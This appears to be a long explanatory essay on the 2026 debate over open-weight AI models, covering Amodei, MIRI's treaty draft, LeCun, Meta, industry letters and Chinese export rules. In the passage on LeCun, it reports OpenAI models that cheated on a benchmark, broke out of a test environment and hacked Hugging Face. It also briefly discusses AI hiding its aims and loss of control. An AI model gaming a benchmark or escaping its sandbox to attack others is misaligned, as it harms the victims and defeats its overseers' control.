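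Amodei's second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. On these risks, he thinks open weights may be riskier, because developers cannot easily guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

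Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about a public release than about a rival state obtaining the same weights. Amodei puts the rival state first, and his three measures reflect that order:

- The United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. He believes that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips. Fewer chips would also mean fewer dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.
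- It should act against "industrial-scale" distillation. Training on another model's outputs takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Amodei thinks it can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. These would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for alignment problems. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

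Only the testing deals directly with misuse, and Amodei conceded that it would work only if it were global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this possible because an AI-assisted bioweapon would hurt China too. He also wanted tests to determine whether open models add to the risk at all, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer.

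Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claims that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. In biology, for instance, an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would need years even if all went well, as they did in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines.

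His use of "necessarily" makes the letter's claim about safeguards easier to reject. The signatories wrote only that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test and strengthen models, which fits his view that nobody knows yet.

### Would his conditions leave anything worth having?

Two days later the journalist Mike Masnick attacked the statement on the technology site Techdirt. He began his headline with *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, then added that the company just wanted to ban everything that makes them good. He argued that if tests can catch dangerous abilities no matter how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and would only hurt cheaper competitors.

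Amodei wants to stop distillation because it helps an authoritarian state catch up, which would worry him even if every distilled model passed every test. He wrote that the open weights are "far less relevant" than the state behind the companies. His statement therefore already answers Masnick's objection, which works against someone who cares only about misuse.

Masnick's argument about the effect is stronger. Amodei acknowledges that many of the companies he accuses publish their weights. If distillation keeps Chinese models within a few months of the frontier, as Amodei says, then stopping it would make the best open models worse for their users, whatever his motives. But Masnick doubts that distillation explains that much. He reports that several people could not see how Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable 5, as the White House alleged, when Fable 5 had been available for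 such a short time.

He also predicts that mandatory testing would become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies could afford. Amodei's exemption partly answers this objection by protecting small companies whose models are modest. It does not cover a small company with a very good model, which is the kind most likely to become a serious competitor to Anthropic.

On security, Masnick appeals to the history of open-source software, where people often find and patch flaws faster because anyone can read the code. Mowshowitz thinks this mostly does not carry over to weights, and there is good reason to agree. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers or more, set by training, and that nobody can read the model's goals from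 them or edit those goals by hand. Outsiders can still discover that a model misbehaves, and can retrain it. But nobody can yet see what faulty weights do and correct them, as a programmer usually can with a faulty line of code.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one, so it stands to gain from almost any limit on its open competitors. Before Anthropic had commented on the letter, The Next Web argued that the company's position was coherent but "extremely convenient". It said that if Moonshot had copied Fable, Anthropic was the only company in the dispute whose business had been directly harmed, but it did not think this made the safety case wrong.

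Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He said he had held the same positions for many years and had set them out in an essay six months earlier. That is evidence that he did not invent them when Kimi K3 appeared, although Anthropic was already selling closed models then. More importantly, he opposed the ban, which would have kept American customers away from some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and his tests would apply to Claude.

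Commercial interest does not explain the whole pattern either. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google and OpenAI depend on the same business model as Anthropic, yet both signed the letter. Mowshowitz thinks they did so because they gave up nothing by signing. Still, if selling closed models were enough to make a company refuse to sign, all three would have refused. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to check Amodei's factual claims about chips and distillation against other people's, but not to dismiss them.

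### Why pause advocates oppose closed laboratories too

MIRI's researchers want tighter limits on open weights than Amodei does. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI and concluded that most of them would need restrictions on open release. If a dangerous model spread widely enough, governments might be unable to control it.

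Some people who fear a catastrophe want limits on open weights because a model is much easier to run than to train. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Inspectors who want to prevent training can therefore concentrate on a small number of very large data centres. Once a catastrophically dangerous model is public, they would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it. Barnett calls the release of such a model "almost impossible" to reverse.

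But Barnett gives the same rating to training one and keeping it private. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's disk. A government could delete such a model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained. He would therefore stop anyone from training it.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted follows this reasoning. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require supervision of those above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes fifteen articles on subjects such as training, chips, research and enforcement, none of which treats a company more leniently for keeping its weights private. According to figures Scher and colleagues cite, two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four and five times the permitted amount. About thirty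 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025, beginning with the closed model GPT-4. The treaty would stop developers from training more models like these, but people could keep using the existing ones.

The draft treaty would also restrict openness in the older sense of sharing research. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. At a factor of 3, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the range the treaty would supervise. At a factor of 60, the same reduction would happen in less than fourteen months. The treaty would therefore forbid signatories to carry out or share some kinds of AI research, which Amodei's statement did not propose.

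MIRI's governance team explained in 2025 why closed development would not satisfy it. It rated four possible futures on the risks of misuse, loss of control, war and permanent authoritarian rule. In one, the US government takes over the race to superintelligence and keeps the technology from its adversaries and from terrorists. The team rated the risk of misuse there as low, but the other three risks as high. It rated the risks of both misuse and loss of control as high under the present arrangement, in which private companies race with little regulation. It called both approaches "reckless and dangerous". These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they show that the team thinks secrecy can keep the technology from terrorists without making a superintelligent AI obey the people who built it.

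The team also expects America's adversaries to steal advanced models before the companies can defend against a state. Scher and colleagues add that even if a company succeeded in controlling a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Buterin has a similar fear, but Scher and colleagues respond to it by arguing that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

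Bourgon's evidence to Canada's parliament showed that MIRI does not oppose open models as such. The protest group PauseAI's demand also concerns development rather than release. In February 2024, when OpenAI's new language models were all closed, the group organised a protest at the company in San Francisco and called for a pause on dangerous AI development.

Alexander declines to single out open weights partly because the big companies do not know how to align a superintelligent AI either. MIRI sees this as a reason to stop the companies too.

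## Why do accelerationists, sceptics and most technology companies back open weights?

Most of the people and companies that campaigned hardest for open weights in 2026 either do not share MIRI's fear of superintelligent AI or leave it out of their arguments. Some want AI to advance as fast as possible. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated and worries far more that a few companies will control what everybody reads. Many of the companies also earn more when models are cheap.

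### Speed and competition

Marc Andreessen, the investor whose manifesto Buterin answered, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In a June interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. According to his firm's summary, he believes AI "will ultimately expand human capability rather than replace it". In February, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he blamed regulation for most of the slowdown in productivity growth since 1971 and presented AI as a chance to reverse that slowdown. If he is right, a rule that delays a model does people much more harm than good.

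Ben Horowitz considers open-source models critical for security, innovation and competition. He discusses why with Jaffee and Puccini, along with what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate the industry (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). In April 2026, a16z accused the Biden administration of a closed-model policy that "locked American innovation behind walls" while Chinese developers took the lead in open-source AI (a16z, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). The firm also called secrecy a delusion, because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals.

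Hendrycks and colleagues share this doubt about secrecy, but they want dangerous models kept closed mainly to stop terrorists from getting them. Terrorists would still lack access if Chinese spies stole the weights and didn't share them. So even if a16z is right about secrecy, it has answered only one argument for keeping models closed.

Someone who cares only about speed might have doubts about open weights. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, notes that programmers who contribute to open-source software mostly give their time, whereas training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Artzi (2026) argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if open developers distil closed models, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model, and a rival can copy most of its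 abilities for $50 million. The rival can charge much less, and the first company may not be able to afford to train its next model.

Investors have a lot of money at stake in the debate over openness, as OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Cheap open models might speed up everybody who uses AI while slowing the companies that advance the frontier, so someone who wants fast progress could support or oppose them.

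### LeCun and control by a few companies

LeCun, who has left Meta, said in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026 that he thinks the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons are "very widely overstated" (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

He began by saying that people increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of going to a library or an original source, and he expects they will soon wear devices with assistants that hear and see whatever they do. He argued that every AI system is biased in some way, and that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants, their biases will shape what people everywhere learn about politics and culture. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason people want a varied press. Most countries cannot train a good model alone, so he thinks they need an open one they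 can adapt.

LeCun and colleagues have started Project Tapestry to build such a model. Each participant would train the model on its own computers with its own cultural material, then share the numbers that encode what the model had learned, but not the material itself. The result would be a global model that any participant could fine-tune. Groups from countries including India, Japan, Kazakhstan and Switzerland have taken part, as have Nvidia and other chip makers. LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in the idea while he worked there, but it "didn't quite fly".

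This argument requires only that good open models exist, not that developers publish every model. A country could build its assistant on a model that was some months behind the frontier and trained without virology papers. LeCun's case against limits on the most dangerous models therefore depends on his claim that the dangers are overstated.

LeCun thinks today's language models mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right moment. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and models can invent things "a little bit". He said AI systems could hardly improve themselves in any other field. But hackers and AI researchers both spend much of their time writing code, so his exception covers two of the abilities that worry people most. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models that were trying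 to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment. They then used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. LeCun may still be right to doubt the danger from bioweapons, though he gave no detailed argument about it. He also has a business interest in language models being limited, since he founded his new company expecting a different kind of AI to bring the next revolution.

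LeCun compared restrictions on AI to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century and called them "akin to medieval obscurantism". The comparison suits a model that people use as a source of information, but it is less apt for one that can act, because a printed manual on picking locks still needs a person to pick the lock.

### Resilience without haste

Other supporters of openness accept that the dangers are real. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who are not accelerationists, stress resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Many measures that build resilience work whatever model an attacker uses. The DNA screening that Greenblatt suggested, for example, works whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed model or a textbook. Someone who expects such measures to prevent most of the harm has less reason to fear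 a release, even if they don't share LeCun's doubts. But the measures take time to put in place, and it is harder to say what would make a society resilient to a superintelligent AI that tried to take over.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the data company Databricks, counts cyberattacks and biological weapons among the real risks of AI and grants that people who take these risks seriously may reasonably want to centralise access. But he thinks few people have examined that instinct, and that centralising access is gradually letting a few private companies choose who does frontier research. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a well-funded research commons that could compete with those companies. A right to publish weights would not provide the money and computers such a commons would need.

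### Who gains when models are cheap

Suppose a law firm pays $100 a month for an assistant that drafts contracts. The company that owns the model gets $60, the cloud company whose chips run it gets $20, and the software company that built the assistant gets $20. Then somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. The $60 fee disappears, competition lowers the price to $50, and three times as many law firms subscribe. The owner of the closed model now receives nothing. For every original customer, the cloud company's revenue rises from $20 to $60, and the software company's rises from $20 to $90.

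Economists call a model and the chips that run it complements, because people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models. Artzi suggests Nvidia also has reason to like open models because, if many companies train and run them, none may be large enough to design its own chips as Google and Amazon do.

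A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) challenged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to open the company's own software so that rivals' chips could run it. Huang's position still makes commercial sense, because a company gains when the things its customers need alongside its product are cheap, but gains nothing from making its own product easy to replace.

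Academics can have self-interested reasons too. Artzi says that academics, himself included, cheer for open models because their research depends on them, though he still takes the arguments on both sides seriously. It is also not always clear which position would serve a company's business interests. Google sells access to closed models, but it also sells cloud computing and applications, so it could gain from cheap models in one part of its business and lose in another.

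### July 2026

On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, officials had explored several options since 2025, including putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host the models.

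That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions. Two days later Huang told Axios that American companies should be allowed to use the models.

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as the leaders of the coalition. Huang shared the letter in his first post on X, in which he wrote that the world needed both closed and open frontier models, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. The signatories did not mention China. They made five main claims for open weights:

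- Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
- More organisations can compete, in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models.
- Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.
- Defenders against cyberattacks need models about as capable as the attackers' models.
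- Outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses, whereas reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

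The first three claims concern the economy, and people can accept them whatever they think of the chance of a catastrophe. The signatories never called a catastrophe unlikely, and they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The word "premature" also leaves room for later limits. A company that would oppose publishing a model able to design a pandemic virus could still sign, so its signature is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI may become.

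The Hugging Face break-in gave some support to the claim that open models help defenders. Axios reported that when the company tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. But the attack came from a closed company's models, and closed companies could partly fix the problem of refusals by giving approved defenders fuller access.

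Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend. On Monday, 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members called open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Amodei published his reply the same day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 corporate signatories, including Amazon, by 2 August. An August version of the letter also lists SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but not Anthropic.

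The White House published an AI framework around the start of August that left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) pointed out that the framework relied on developers cooperating voluntarily, which left it unclear what the administration would do about Chinese developers.

### Did any of the first 25 sell a closed frontier model?

Tom's Hardware reported on the day of the letter that "none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model." If true, this would fit the commercial explanation very well.

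Meta is the main problem for the claim. It introduced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier open-source strategy. It released an updated version on 9 July (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026), about two weeks before it signed. The software engineer Addy Osmani described Muse Spark as closed and available only through an API, and counted Meta among the frontier laboratories. One could reply that Muse Spark was not quite good enough to count as frontier, since Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft is another awkward case, because it has sold access to OpenAI's closed models through its cloud for years.

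A safer claim is that none of the original signatories depended mainly on selling access to its own closed frontier model. OpenAI signed within days, so even this claim no longer held for the full list.

### The letter on pacing AI

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for people to understand or control. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

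*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists Microsoft employees among the signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz named SpaceX as the one company conspicuously missing.

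| Company | Open-weights letter | Employees' signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign | 533 |
| OpenAI | Signed within days | 330 |
| Google | Signed within days | 191 |
| Meta | Original signatory | 62 |
| Microsoft | Original signatory | Some, number unknown |
| SpaceX | Signed by August | "Conspicuously missing", according to Mowshowitz |

OpenAI is the clearest overlap because the company itself backed both letters. In its statement on the second, it said it hoped to develop the tools for pacing with other laboratories and "the open-source community". Google, Meta and Microsoft each signed one letter, and some of their employees signed the other. The signatories from Meta's staff were few but senior, including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue.

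The two requests are compatible, because a company can want people to be free to publish today's models and also want governments to be able to slow the arrival of much stronger ones. The overlap at OpenAI is good evidence that at least one large developer saw no conflict between them.

It is much weaker evidence about individual beliefs. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may disagree with their employers about open weights, and most employees did not sign. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or not heard about it in time.

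The signatories also differed in how dangerous they thought AI was. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping, expected many superintelligent AIs to coexist with people, and reassured accelerationist followers that the pause would not last forever. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately vague so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that this vagueness was "softpedaling".

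The two letters could still conflict later. A slowdown, like a halt, would have to bind developers of open models too. A company that had signed the first letter and endorsed the second would then have to decide whether restricting open models was still premature.

### Meta's changes of policy

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2024 letter that open-source AI was "the world's best shot" at using the technology to bring opportunity and security to everyone (quoted in Intelligibberish, *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story*). Meta's Llama models had already made open weights popular with many developers. A year later, he cited the risks of superintelligence and said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). When Meta released Muse Spark as a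 closed model in April 2026, he promised that the Muse family would also include new open models (Ars Technica, 2026, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*).

Meta resumed publishing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which was small enough to run on a laptop, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Zuckerberg explained why in an essay the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He was surprised that so many people who develop AI were "so filled with doom", and thought it wrong to conclude that only an extreme concentration of power could be safe. He argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people have conflicting values. He wants very many people and businesses to have superintelligent agents that check one another, much as Altman hoped in 2015.

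Zuckerberg illustrated this with lawyers. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly, but courts would become fairer if everyone had one. He made the same argument about cybersecurity. The lawyer example works because both sides in court face the same judge and rules, and neither can win by striking first. An attacker with a new biological virus does not face such limits. Zuckerberg replied that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and that governments should control dangerous materials and approve cures faster. He admitted that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk and said he would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear, so he, like Alexander, is relying on a warning that comes in time.

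Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. He accepts that such a system might get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same amount of power. At that rate, a system with just over 1 per cent of the world's computing power would outmatch everyone else combined, and one with 5 per cent would have more than five times as much effective computing power as the rest. He proposes that companies build enough capacity to compete at self-improvement while most of it still serves people's own goals. But using most of the hardware for people's goals would not preserve the balance unless the efficiency gains also spread quickly. Publishing each improved model might spread them, but Meta does not promise to do that.

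Zuckerberg also reasoned that once billions of people trust personal agents, developers "will have solved alignment", because people would not adopt agents that act against their interests. Widespread use would show that people trust the agents, but that trust could be mistaken, especially in an AI that can hide its aims.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes responses to the essay. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety non-profit the Future of Life Institute, noted that Meta's own AI was among the models that had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source, but said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit.

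In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and can run on two powerful desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and tests for the most severe risks, which the company says the model passed. The licence limits commercial use, so the model is open-weight but not open-source AI in the strict sense.

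Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, now its chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and testing models and holding some back fits that paper better than it fits the tone of Zuckerberg's essay.

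Kitson contrasts the decision with Zuckerberg's warning that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because a company can let people use a model without publishing its weights. But OpenAI and Anthropic could defend their closed models in the same way. Zuckerberg's essay also contains a commercial reason for keeping the best model closed. He wrote that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that talks less about doom than its rivals can still have good reasons not to publish its weights.

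## Why do governments that disagree about AI risk promote open models?

China, the United States, France, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Since then the five governments have talked about risk differently. China's president warns of losing control of AI, whereas the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Yet all five have backed open models. Each wants the rest of the world to build on its own country's models, or at least wants to avoid depending on another country's.

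### China: openness for a country short of chips

Chinese President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He also said that AI must always stay under human control, and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

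Some observers took the speech as a promise. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) concluded that China was not going to walk away from open source. But The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Xi's phrase is a 2017 slogan that predates today's language models, and that state media also apply it to datasets and chip designs. A statement from the same conference included a request that governments respect companies' own choices about intellectual property. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as a sign that officials want both openness and security and have not decided how to balance them. The speech shows that officials favor openness in general, but it does not commit them to allowing any particular release.

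Governments have good economic reasons to promote open models. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States and that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies put $350 billion or more into AI, and comparable Chinese companies put in under $40 billion.

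A company short of chips must divide them between training its next model and serving customers with its current one. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, needs 8,000 for training, and has enough customers to keep 20,000 busy. If it sells access only through its own service, the remaining 2,000 chips can meet only a tenth of the demand. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies elsewhere can serve those customers on their own chips, including Nvidia chips that American law bars the developer from buying. The model then spreads further, though the developer earns nothing from most of that use unless its licence requires the cloud companies to pay it a share.

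Publishing model weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes switching to another company's chips difficult. When a popular model's weights are public, every chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to run that model well. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight Chinese chipmakers were running DeepSeek's latest model on the day of its release. Sharma adds that adapting a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the models have not yet tied anyone to Chinese hardware.

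China's late start also favored open models. Foreign customers had little reason to trust an unfamiliar Chinese supplier with their data, but they could run an open model on their own machines without sending the supplier anything. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, kept its best model closed in 2024 and changed its policy after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. Li Zixuan, a Zhipu director, said the company could not otherwise get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (quoted in Cheung and Wang).

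Open models could also help the Chinese state weaken American rivals by undercutting their prices. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists this as one of five reasons for the strategy, along with prestige abroad and low training costs.

Chinese open models have spread. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8 per cent, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026 Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 per cent. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may serve a million people with a model it downloaded once, and other downloads may never be used. But new models built on Chinese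 ones have also multiplied, and in September 2025 they made up 63 per cent of all new adaptations on the site.

Some Chinese scholars hope that China will gain influence as other countries adopt its open models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang cite, argues that these countries will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with the models. He calls this using technology to carry rules.

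Cheung and Wang give sovereignty as another motive. A ministry or army that has the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off. That is a good reason for the Chinese state to have the weights of Chinese models, but a much weaker reason to let foreigners download them, because the state could get a private copy from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The commercial and diplomatic motives explain publication better.

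### Why the risks have not yet changed China's policy

Webster considers why officials who say they fear misuse and loss of control still allow these releases. He doubts that they worry much about dissidents using open models, since anyone trying to reach many Chinese people online must get past identity checks and surveillance. Cyberattacks are a more plausible concern, but China's systems were already vulnerable to foreign states, and a criminal needs skill and computing power as well as a good model. If officials became alarmed about biological weapons, they could tell developers to remove dangerous material from the training data and still let them publish the models.

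The last part of his explanation depends on China being behind the United States. Chinese experts expect that if advanced AI produces some new kind of disaster, it will happen to the Americans first, which would give officials time to stop the next Chinese release. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people who download a very large model cannot run it at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that could, the United States, already has better models.

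Neither argument requires a low estimate of the danger. An official could think a catastrophe quite likely and still expect a Chinese release to add little to the risk. But the reasoning depends on a warning from America arriving before China publishes a model with the same fault. A six-month gap leaves little time to discover the problem, convince the government and stop a release.

### What the draft export controls would change

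Chinese officials have begun to prepare for models they might not want to share. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It said one aim was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and alter malicious software on their own.

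The draft has two levels. Companies could not export "prohibited" technologies at all, and would need a licence for "restricted" ones. The prohibited group includes AI for generating malicious code, and also, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, explains when a large model would fall into the restricted group. Any one of three conditions is enough:

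- its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all pass the second threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but 荣 puts it in the top ten. The draft exempts any technology that is already public through an open-source release or a scientific paper, so of these four models, only the closed ERNIE 5.0 would face real limits. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or an API, because the developer would not be handing over the technology itself.

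Publishing a model for the first time, however, would count as an export. The ministry says it will grant automatic licences for open-sourcing, so that companies can export almost as soon as they file, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. This would hardly slow developers down at first, but once they have to file before publishing, officials could stop a particular release by no longer treating its licence as automatic. Some companies are already filing under the interim rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a 22 October state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

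The draft is only partly about dangerous models. 荣 connects it with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Controls on transferring ownership abroad would make such a sale harder, whether or not the technology was dangerous. Because the draft exempts public technology, it would not restrict a published model, even one that is good at hacking.

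Several Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a tiered system in which developers would only have to register basic models, the government would assess the security of frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models would in principle stay closed. Huang Li would forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone synthesise a biological or chemical weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends something close to this, but to defend the United States rather than China. Cheung and Wang think the idea of tiers is gaining support in China, but it had not become law when they wrote in August.

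### The United States: for American open models, against Chinese ones

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, left developers free to decide whether to publish their weights, but directed the government to support open models, which had strategic value because they might become global standards. It also called for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. Days later in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to a report preserved in News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. He said China would "actively promote" open-source AI, according to Seed Daily.

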